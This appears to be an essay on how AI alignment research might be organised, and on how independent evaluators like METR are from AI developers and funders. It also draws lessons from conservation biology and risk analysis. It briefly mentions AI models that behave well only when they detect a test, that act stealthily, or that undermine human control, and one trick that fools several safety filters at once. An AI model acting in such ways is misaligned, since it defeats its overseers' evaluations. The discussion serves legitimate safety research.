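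A high correlation may also mean that more capable models really are safer in some ways, perhaps because they understand instructions better. In that case the benchmark measures safety correctly, but safety researchers could probably work on something else. The correlation is also calculated across whole models, so it can't show what a particular method does. To find that out, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without, and compare both safety and capability.

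Some people who favour integration think spillover from safety research into capabilities can be useful. A developer is more likely to adopt a safety method that also makes the product better, and may drop one that makes it worse. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much safety the method adds and how much sooner it brings dangerous systems.

A more extreme objection, from *AI Safety* (2024), is that if AI systems are certain to fail eventually, safety measures may just let developers build more powerful systems before the failure comes. Giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall sooner or later would have a similar effect. She would climb higher and so fall further, and it would be kinder not to give her any.

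The conclusion follows if the fall is certain, but it may not if chalk makes a fall less likely. Suppose that without chalk she has a 50% chance of falling 10 metres, and with it a 10% chance of falling 20 metres. The average fall drops from 5 metres to 2. If harm is proportional to height, chalk helps whenever it reduces the chance of a fall by a larger factor than it increases the height. But a 20-metre fall is probably much more than twice as bad as a 10-metre one.

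The argument also applies to a separate discipline, so people who think disaster is unavoidable should be suspicious of alignment research in either setting. For everyone else, the danger is a method that makes today's models reliable enough to sell but stops working on more powerful ones.

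## The case for a shared society across disciplines

Supporters of a shared society think alignment needs people from several disciplines, and that no single discipline is likely to train them all. Suppose a company wants its language model to advise nurses on drug doses. Machine learning researchers can train the model, but a safety engineer would know more about how small faults combine into an accident. A psychologist could test whether a tired nurse notices a wrong dose. A lawyer would ask who is liable if the error goes unnoticed, and a mathematician could work out how much the test results prove. Members of the society would stay in their professions but follow common standards for reporting results.

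Such a society would control less than a discipline does. It could run a meeting and a journal, whose editors might ask both an engineer and a psychologist to review a paper on the nursing model. The editors could reject papers that omit facts such as the worst result the researchers found and whether any outsider checked it. But a law school would still decide whether to promote the lawyer, universities would control degrees, and the company would decide who could examine the model.

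### How far apart the groups are

The best data concern the division between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased loan decisions, while safety researchers pay more attention to what increasingly capable systems might do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined how often people in the two fields write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

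They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field. To test whether chance could explain the split, they kept the links and shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
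| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is good evidence of a real division. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, but the other two rows suggest that this dependence is mostly a general feature of co-authorship networks. The best-connected 1% would carry more than half of the paths even if the labels meant nothing. The two camps are also less distinct than the 83.1% figure suggests, because 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields. Researchers may also read each other's papers without writing any together.

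In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model scored 95.4% of the papers low on both and only 59 papers high on both. The researchers call the low-scoring papers "disengaged", which is a little harsh, since someone writing about a narrow technical problem may have no reason to bring up ethics.

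About three in ten of those 59 papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a quarter with methods for learning what people value. None dealt with robustness, the topic of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Safety and ethics research seem to overlap on whose values a model should follow, but hardly at all on whether it keeps working under attack.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026. They asked about "human research", meaning collecting data directly from people through interviews, experiments or similar methods. Researchers of every kind valued it more than they practised it. Technical researchers valued it less than those who study AI in its social setting, and they collaborated least across disciplines.

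Survey respondents read about four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction, and rated how useful various methods would be for studying each. For serious present-day risks, the social researchers rated human research 0.74 points above methods such as automated benchmarks. The gap was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Together, these estimates imply a gap of only 0.09 points for technical researchers considering serious future risks. Their near indifference may be sensible, since some of these risks, such as human extinction, can't be tested in a trial.

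Money also explains some of the reluctance. One participant had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of a cross-disciplinary conference, so the wider field is probably more divided than their sample.

### What safety engineers think alignment researchers have missed

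The study of AI safety and ethics leaves out a third group, the engineers who make aircraft, reactors and medical devices safe. In *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post, Francis Rhys Ward pointed out that these engineers and alignment researchers both say they work on "AI safety" but mean different things by it. Ward, who had worked with the engineers and was about to start a doctorate in safe AI, thought each group could use the other's methods.

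In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, York engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call their own work "downstream" because it begins with the place where people will use a system. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force around frail residents, while in a factory the most important precaution may be to let maintenance staff switch off its autonomy before approaching it. "Upstream" researchers study what a general-purpose model can do in any setting, such as help someone make a weapon.

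McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream researchers borrow the idea of a common cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Engineers routinely look for such shared weaknesses. Suppose a developer has three filters and each misses one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, one harmful request in a million gets past all three. But if one in 1,000 uses a trick that fools every filter, about one in 1,000 gets through. A developer who tested each filter separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the rate by a factor of about a thousand.

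Alignment researchers have already borrowed another engineering idea, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that alignment researchers took the name but left out much of the method. Alignment safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model by pointing to tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Engineers start the argument during design and update it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and passing its tests is only part of the evidence.

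Feakins and colleagues give an example of what can happen when researchers in two fields don't talk to each other. An influential alignment paper recommended that developers review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report, a major review for governments, repeated the advice. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers had originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. There may still be a good argument for using risk cases in AI, but the paper covered them only briefly, and a reviewer from safety engineering would probably have asked for that argument.

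The York engineers are defending their own field's methods, and some of these may not transfer well. Engineers in that field usually trace a possible accident to particular faults, such as a sticking valve, but a trained model has no part that corresponds to the valve. McDermid and colleagues also admit that their field is struggling to adapt quickly enough to AI. So engineers would also have a good deal to learn from a shared society.

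### Three attempts to bring people together

IASEAI comes closest to what supporters want. Its council has committees on community, research, policy and education, and the community committee includes Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face and Francesca Rossi of IBM, according to the CDAC Network. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the association's 2025 conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. So the association can agree on priorities, though a technical standard would be much harder to agree on.

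The 2026 conference was the first to produce peer-reviewed proceedings. IASEAI (2026) reports that it received 300 papers, sent them to reviewers without the authors' names and accepted 92. The organisers replaced the usual separate sessions on alignment, fairness and policy with a programme built around questions that no one field could answer, such as how to protect vulnerable users or what part AI should play in war. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes a workshop where researchers from Germany and Oxford discussed what makes human oversight of an AI system effective and how this relates to European law.

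This did not always get people to engage with one another. One participant told Bo and colleagues that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how a conference can fail when people share a building and politely divide up the topics but never discuss where they disagree.

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, offers funding to attract researchers from other fields. It has no members and sets no standards for the research community. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the first 60 projects cover subjects from mathematics to cognitive science. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who remain professors at Yale and MIT, are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI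 system affect its behaviour.

With £27 million from governments, companies and charities, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can offer researchers grants of up to £1 million, computing power and an alignment expert to discuss ideas with. But grants don't necessarily create a lasting community. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026 but now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

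By comparison, mathematicians give up almost nothing by accepting Levine's invitation from September 2026. It comes with an online collection of open problems that require no experience in AI safety. One is about two programs that can read each other's code, where each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic implies that both will find a proof and cooperate, even though the condition looks circular. Real programs can't search forever, so the open problem is to find how long a proof they must be able to search for. A logician could solve it and publish the answer in a logic journal.

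That journal's reviewers could check the proof, but they might not know whether it matters for real AI agents. Levine also points out a danger in the other direction. Mathematicians once treated cryptography and statistics as other people's subjects, and Levine thinks the profession marginalised itself by doing so. A shared society could make it easier to repeat that mistake if mathematics departments decided that alignment now belonged to the society.

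### Would it hold together?

A society this broad may agree on too little to set standards. The first definitions committee of the Society for Risk Analysis couldn't agree on what "risk" meant, even though that society had a narrower subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that merging the safety and ethics communities, or their philosophies, may be neither possible nor desirable. They would start with problems the two communities already share. For example, researchers in both worry that a model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. A journal could require authors to report how they checked for this, even if researchers still disagreed about whether bias or extinction matters more.

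A shared society could probably require its members to disclose more about their work long before it could settle how much evidence is enough. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a social researcher said people could learn a lot from ten careful interviews. Requiring every paper to include human participants might lead to what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", or token studies that make research look better grounded than it is.

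Another worry is that technical researchers will leave IASEAI, as many engineers left the Society for Risk Analysis. Technical researchers already have NeurIPS and will soon have the Alignment Journal, and they seem the least interested in working with other disciplines. For now, though, IASEAI may be more likely to lose its ethicists. A governance researcher complained to Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference include technical work, such as tests of whether leading models can act stealthily, alongside papers on European law and mental health.

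To keep both technical researchers and ethicists, the society would have to offer them something they can't get in their own fields. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly. Technical researchers would find this a serious engineering problem, and ethicists would have a say in what "fairly" means. Roytburg and Miller also want reviewers from both fields to judge joint work.

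Careers are the hardest problem for a shared society, because it leaves them to the parent disciplines. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks and building more capable AI, told Bo and colleagues of a plan to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. But researchers in the survey rated harm to their careers as a fairly small obstacle to human research, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time. The survey would have missed anyone who had already left the field.

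IASEAI offers authors a partial way around the problem by publishing some papers only as titles and abstracts, which normally leaves authors free to submit the full paper to a venue their own department respects. It published 35 of the 92 papers it accepted in 2026 this way. Bo and colleagues would also like students to have supervisors from two disciplines, but the society would have to persuade universities to agree.

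## Who the researchers depend on

The doctoral student who planned to make alignment work look like ordinary AI research depended on an adviser in machine learning. The staff of METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, have no such adviser, but they can't do much of their work unless AI companies give them access. A field can free its researchers from one of these kinds of dependence without freeing them from the other.

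A field is independent of its parent discipline if its members can publish, find jobs and win promotion without the approval of the parent's reviewers and employers. It is independent of industry if they can study a company's product and report what they find without that company's money, help or permission. A mathematician with a permanent university post and a public grant may be independent of industry but not of the parent discipline. No AI company can stop their alignment work, but their colleagues may decide that it isn't proper mathematics and promote someone else. METR is independent of the parent discipline but not of industry, and an alignment researcher who works for a developer may be independent of neither.

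### Timber money and corporate sponsors

A dispute in Oregon shows what can happen to a researcher who lacks both. In 2002 the Biscuit fire burned about 500,000 acres of remote forest. Dan Donato, a graduate student at Oregon State University's College of Forestry, led a study of areas where loggers then removed the dead trees. The team found that logging killed seedlings and left more fuel on the forest floor than doing nothing, and the journal *Science* accepted the paper.

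In January 2006 John Sessions, a professor of forest engineering at the same college, and several colleagues wrote to the editors to try to delay the paper and add a rebuttal. Sessions had been lobbying Congress for a bill to open the burned area to intensive logging. The Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that had funded the research, froze Donato's money and restored it only after a public outcry. The dean's e-mails came out after a state legislator held hearings. Carla Wise, a conservation biologist, reported in an essay for High Country News that they showed the dean had worked closely with the timber industry and tried to help Donato's critics. The dean apologised and survived a vote of no confidence.

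The college also had a financial interest in logging, because Oregon taxes harvested timber and spends part of the revenue on the university's forest research. That doesn't prove the tax influenced anyone, and Sessions said the critics only wanted to help the team fix a poor report before it became permanent. Wise was writing an opinion piece and sided with Donato.

The editors of *Science* treated the letter as an attempt at censorship. They told the critics to submit a technical comment, the journal's usual form for scientific objections. The critics eventually did, and according to Wise the study held up. The editors could be firm because they didn't need anything from the college or the timber companies. A separate journal of conservation biology could also have protected the paper, but it couldn't have restored the frozen funding.

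Risk analysts worried about industry's influence from the start, since many of them worked for it. In 1995 the Society for Risk Analysis dropped a plan to seat corporate sponsors on its advisory board because it feared outside domination. That decision covered only the society's own board. The Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, a university research group, took money from companies and trade associations. In 2001 President George W. Bush nominated its founder, John Graham, to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that some of the centre's donors had a stake in those regulations, but the Senate confirmed Graham.

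Corporate funding doesn't show that a risk estimate is wrong. If the data and assumptions are public, a critic can rework the estimate and look for mistakes. Critics often can't do that for the most advanced AI models, because the companies hold the data.

### What outsiders need from a developer

Researchers who want to know whether a company's newest model behaves well only when it detects a test need access to the model, preferably before its release. They would also like to read the text it writes while working through a problem, which may mention the possibility of a test. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to both for their most capable internal models in early 2026.

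The researchers then need computing power. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million trials. If each trial takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the trials cost $300,000. If each is a long task that takes a million tokens, they cost $30 million. Few nonprofits could pay that, which helps explain why METR accepts free tokens from developers.

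Tests alone don't reveal how the company trained the model or what went wrong in the process. The researchers need internal records and conversations with staff to learn that. They usually get these only by signing an agreement that lets the company remove confidential information from what they publish, so they also need permission to report what they learned.

A company can refuse at any of these stages. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights, which anyone with enough computing power can download and test without asking. This meets the first requirement but doesn't give researchers the internal records.

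In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the six METR employees Anthropic brought in work in its offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators probably can't study a company's confidential systems without some operational dependence of this kind.

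### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic offered data on each main stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

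METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
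| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Readers can debate these numbers. The lower estimate in the last row, for example, could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. But METR relied more on other evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. The redactions include estimates of how fast training methods are improving and details of what might slow the work down. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

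Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. People who worry about capability spillover should take this reason seriously, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

METR still learned things from its access that nobody could have learned from outside. In its public report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative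 than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could study. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power. It includes a public snapshot of the company's own figures, but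 METR's assessment doesn't verify them.

### How freely can a guest criticise?

METR has criticised Anthropic in public before. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and said the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). For instance, a survey of staff was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

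The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What a company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, from a pilot in February and March | Withdraw without anyone outside knowing, or remove non-public information, but not veto the report | METR left out some supporting details without saying where |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
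| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and didn't use it. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a report the company had written, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. The November team saw much more but could publish a smaller share of it. Evaluators who ask for deeper access should probably expect to publish a smaller share of what they see.

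A company may not need to redact anything if the evaluator is already careful about what it publishes. METR acknowledged in its report on the pilot that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It objected only to fairly serious redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out a weak claim may be ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, since a government or a customer would want to know which company is the most careless.

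SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Gyges also considers free tokens a form of payment, because tokens are AI companies' main product.

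Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment in November. METR's findings were more critical than one would expect from an evaluator that only wanted to stay friendly. METR also reported that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But none of this answers Gyges's point about power, since Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

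### Where the money comes from

Researchers who don't work for an AI developer still need someone to pay them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants and direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. If the number of grantmakers stayed the same, each would then direct an average of roughly $17 million to $33 million a year.

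A researcher who has given up on machine learning's grant panels may have to persuade an even smaller group. Funders can also influence what people study before anyone applies. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* asked for technical safety research on possible misalignment in AI systems. A foundation that invites proposals on some problems gives researchers a reason to choose them over others, much as a conference committee does.

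Gyges describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main source of money for nonprofit work on AI and says its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR began inside another nonprofit that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but reports that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits there is no proof.

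A funder's investments can give it a reason to avoid research that might lower their value. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 30% of it in shares of one AI developer. Researchers it funds persuade a government to delay that developer's next model, and the shares lose half their value. The foundation loses $1.5 billion, or 15% of what it can give away. Its staff may fund such researchers anyway, and Open Philanthropy did support MIRI, whose leaders are among the industry's harshest critics. But even an honest grantmaker choosing between two proposals might prefer the one less likely to cause such a loss.

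Relying on money from AI shares also carries a practical risk. When the shares rise, safety researchers may get more money, which is useful if the danger from AI is rising too. If the shares crashed, nonprofits could lose their grants just as developers were cutting their own safety teams. Nobody seems to have published how much of the field's income depends on these shares, so the size of the funding risk is unclear.

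Government funding is less exposed to the stock market, but the public examples involve much less money. Even the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project got some of its £27 million from companies and charities. A university salary also gives some protection. If a donor withdraws, a professor with a permanent post may have to let go of a student or buy less computing power, while a small institute may have to close.

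### China's university groups

AI safety research is more concentrated in universities in China than it is worldwide. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, identified 28 key research groups in a July 2026 report, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In the 2025 worldwide headcount, university groups held only about a fifth of the technical positions. The first figure counts groups and the second counts people, but the difference is large enough to be real.

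The Chinese groups published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models, co-authored roughly one in ten. Two single months are a crude measure of growth, but the rise is consistent with the one at international conferences.

Independent researchers in China have "basically no money", according to Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, and 14.6 billion of that went to scientific research, but the statistics don't separate out AI safety. Foreign donors have to register an office or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Commercial safety firms need customers, so they have reason to work on what companies will buy.

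This makes China a rough example of alignment research that has stayed with its parent disciplines. Its researchers depend less on a few wealthy donors and more on universities and the state. Since 2023 the country's charity law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese researchers can download many of the country's leading models, so they may need less help from companies to test them. But a count of papers can't show whether they could publish a finding that embarrassed a favoured company or a ministry.

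### Independence under each arrangement

A separate alignment discipline would mostly make its researchers more independent of mainstream machine learning. They could judge one another's papers and hire one another, and machine learning professors could no longer block a career by calling the work uninteresting. But separation could easily make them more dependent on donors. Conservation biologists soon had university programmes to employ them, whereas more than half of the technical safety positions in the 2025 headcount were at nonprofits, training programmes and small companies. If a separate discipline kept that pattern, a few donors could influence its research as much as conference reviewers do now.

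Within machine learning, whom researchers depend on varies greatly by employer. A professor with a permanent job can antagonize a developer without losing their salary, but they depend on colleagues for promotion and may want the developer's computing power. A researcher on the developer's staff has the best access but needs the company's permission for almost everything else. Both count as mainstream machine learning researchers, so integrating alignment into the field would by itself do little to determine how independent its researchers are from industry.

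A shared society would cost much less to run than a discipline, and its members would have many different employers, so a company that could pressure one member couldn't pressure most of the others. The society couldn't get anyone into a developer's office, but its members could agree on minimum terms. For example, they could refuse any evaluation unless they may say whether the company removed anything and whether their findings depended on the removed material. METR was already allowed to disclose this in its November assessment. If every serious evaluator insisted on the same terms, a developer couldn't choose a more obliging one. The Alignment Journal could set the same rule for its authors.

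Under such a rule, readers would know that something was missing but couldn't see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing, because researchers don't yet have settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. They first need to look at the evidence and argue about what it means. A few evaluators under confidentiality agreements can't have that argument on behalf of a whole field, however honest they are.

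None of the three arrangements gives anyone a legal right to enter a company and inspect it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors governments place in banks. Gyges objects that those supervisors work for the government and that a bank can't send them away. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence. A law that guaranteed access would help evaluators whether they worked in a separate discipline, a computer science department or a shared society. It would also make them depend more on the government, and a federal agency froze Donato's money.

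## Whether research with a mission is believed

Researchers can have secure jobs, good access to a model and complete freedom to publish, and people may still not believe them. Many go into alignment research because they already think AI could do great harm. Readers may reasonably wonder whether these researchers would have noticed evidence against their warnings.

Some scientists think researchers in a field with a mission should be open about their values. They argue that stating them is more honest, since everyone has values, and reduces trust only slightly. Others think people will discount findings from a field with a declared cause, even correct ones.

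Navaie cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought science depended on a few norms. One is disinterestedness, meaning scientists shouldn't let a personal stake affect their findings. Another is organised scepticism, the habit of testing every claim, whoever makes it. Researchers in a field that exists to prevent a disaster will struggle to look disinterested. They can still be sceptical, but they have to test findings that help their cause as strictly as findings that hurt it.

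### A society that would not take sides

Soulé wrote his values into the paper that defined conservation biology. The Society for Risk Analysis instead described itself in its early days as "religiously neutral" on controversial issues, which Deisler and Schwing explain meant scrupulously neutral. Its members could still argue for any policy they liked, as long as they didn't seem to be speaking for the other members.

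The society could legally have done more, because it had the same tax status as trade associations, which lobby. Some members wanted it to take positions, partly to gain prestige and attract new members. Opponents replied that the members were too diverse to agree on positions and that trying to agree might split the society.

In 1986 or 1987 the society's council considered sending a witness to a lawsuit to testify only about the science. It refused, because the testimony would still help one side and people would think the society had chosen that side. The Red Book had separated scientific assessment from policy decisions a few years earlier, but the council apparently doubted that anyone would recognize this distinction in a courtroom. An alignment society would have the same problem if a court asked it whether a developer had tested a model properly.

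To stay neutral, the society also declined to comment on the Delaney Clause, a federal ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, even though its members probably knew as much about that subject as anyone in the country.

In 1993 a committee asked members whether the society should make policy statements. It planned a vote for the following year, but the vote seems never to have happened. As a compromise, the society began sponsoring briefings for Congressional staff in 1995. Members spoke at them from their own expertise and stated no position for the society. John Ahearne, who became president-elect at the end of 1999, recalled that staff writing risk analysis into new laws often badly misunderstood it.

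Staying neutral did not protect risk analysis from attack. In 2000, Gail Charnley, the outgoing president of the Society for Risk Analysis, wrote in its *RISK newsletter* that critics were calling risk assessment a "bogus discipline". They wanted governments to rely on the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". Because they objected to the method, the society couldn't have satisfied them by keeping quiet about particular laws.

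Members discussed the rule again at a round table in 1999. Bernard Goldstein warned that if members didn't speak up for science and risk analysis, other people would, and members probably wouldn't like what those people said. Paul Slovic expected official positions to cause bitter fights. In his research, male and female scientists often saw risks very differently, as did industry and university scientists, and people who wanted a more equal society and people who preferred a hierarchy.

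Slovic's finding is a good reason for a diverse society not to take positions, but it also casts doubt on neutrality. If values affect experts' estimates of risk anyway, neutrality may only make those values harder to see. The round table suggested that members first try to agree on some principles of risk assessment. The council accepted a draft in June 2000, but by the end of that year the society still hadn't decided whether to take positions on policy.

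### Conservation biologists and unwelcome results

In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend sent *Nature* an analysis that combined many earlier plant studies. He and his colleagues had found that the number of plant species in a typical local area was not falling. Some native species had disappeared, but new ones had arrived, and in many places the total had risen.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that species are dying out worldwide. Suppose there are ten islands, each with ten plant species that grow nowhere else, for 100 species in all. If each island loses two of its own species and gains the same two weeds from the mainland, every island still has ten species, but the ten together have only 82.

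One reviewer acknowledged that Vellend's team had explained the distinction carefully, but thought journalists would ignore it and report that biological diversity was not declining. The reviewer also thought the paper should meet a higher standard because of its "large policy implications." *Nature* rejected the paper. Another leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, soon published it, and the feared headlines didn't appear. The journalist Keith Kloor tells the story in "The Science Police," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

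The reviewer had a point, since a claim that could mislead millions of people deserves careful checking. But an exaggerated report of decline could mislead them too, so reviewers should check it just as carefully. Vellend was more worried about other reviewers, who might mark a paper down for the same reason without saying so.

In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, the ecologist Peter Kareiva said that in thirty years as an editor he had never seen reviewers criticise an article that confirmed "doom", while any article with better news "gets hammered". When one paper found no decline in certain warblers, he said, reviewers attacked it because they feared it would weaken the case against cutting down tropical forests.

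Kareiva was a party to the dispute, and these are only anecdotes. Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist, objected in Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Cops on the Science Beat?* (2017) that Kloor's handful of cases couldn't show how common such behaviour was. The magazine also printed a reply from researchers in Britain, Australia and the United States who said Kloor had reversed the meaning of their work. And the unwelcome result did get into prominent journals. In 2014 *Science* published a study of 100 local communities of species that, like Vellend's, found no systematic loss of diversity.

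To measure the bias, editors could send some reviewers a paper reporting a decline and others a paper with identical methods and the opposite result. If the second group asked for more evidence, Kareiva would be right. An alignment journal could run the same experiment with papers on whether models deceive their users.

Conservation biologists also quarrelled over values. Kareiva testified for environmentalists in a 1990s case over the spotted owl. He remembered the loggers who sat at the back of the courtroom with their children and held signs that read "You care more about owls than my children." By 2012 he was chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity, and he and Michelle Marvier were arguing that conservationists should work with companies and consider people's needs.

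Soulé replied that their approach would hasten ecological collapse. In 2013 he, the biologist E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the charity's president to complain about its chief scientist, whose views they called "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". The next year more than 200 environmental scientists signed an appeal in *Nature* for an end to the personal attacks. Its two writers said the attacks were delaying funding and progress.

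Both men wanted to protect nature. But a person who joins a field because of its values may see a colleague's disagreement about them as a betrayal, and complain to the colleague's employer instead of replying in a journal. Also in 2012, the editor of *Conservation Biology* lost her job after trying to remove advocacy statements from research papers, according to a report in *Science* that Kloor quotes. The order of events doesn't prove that she lost her job for this reason, but it would worry an outsider who wanted to know whether the journal kept findings separate from campaigning.

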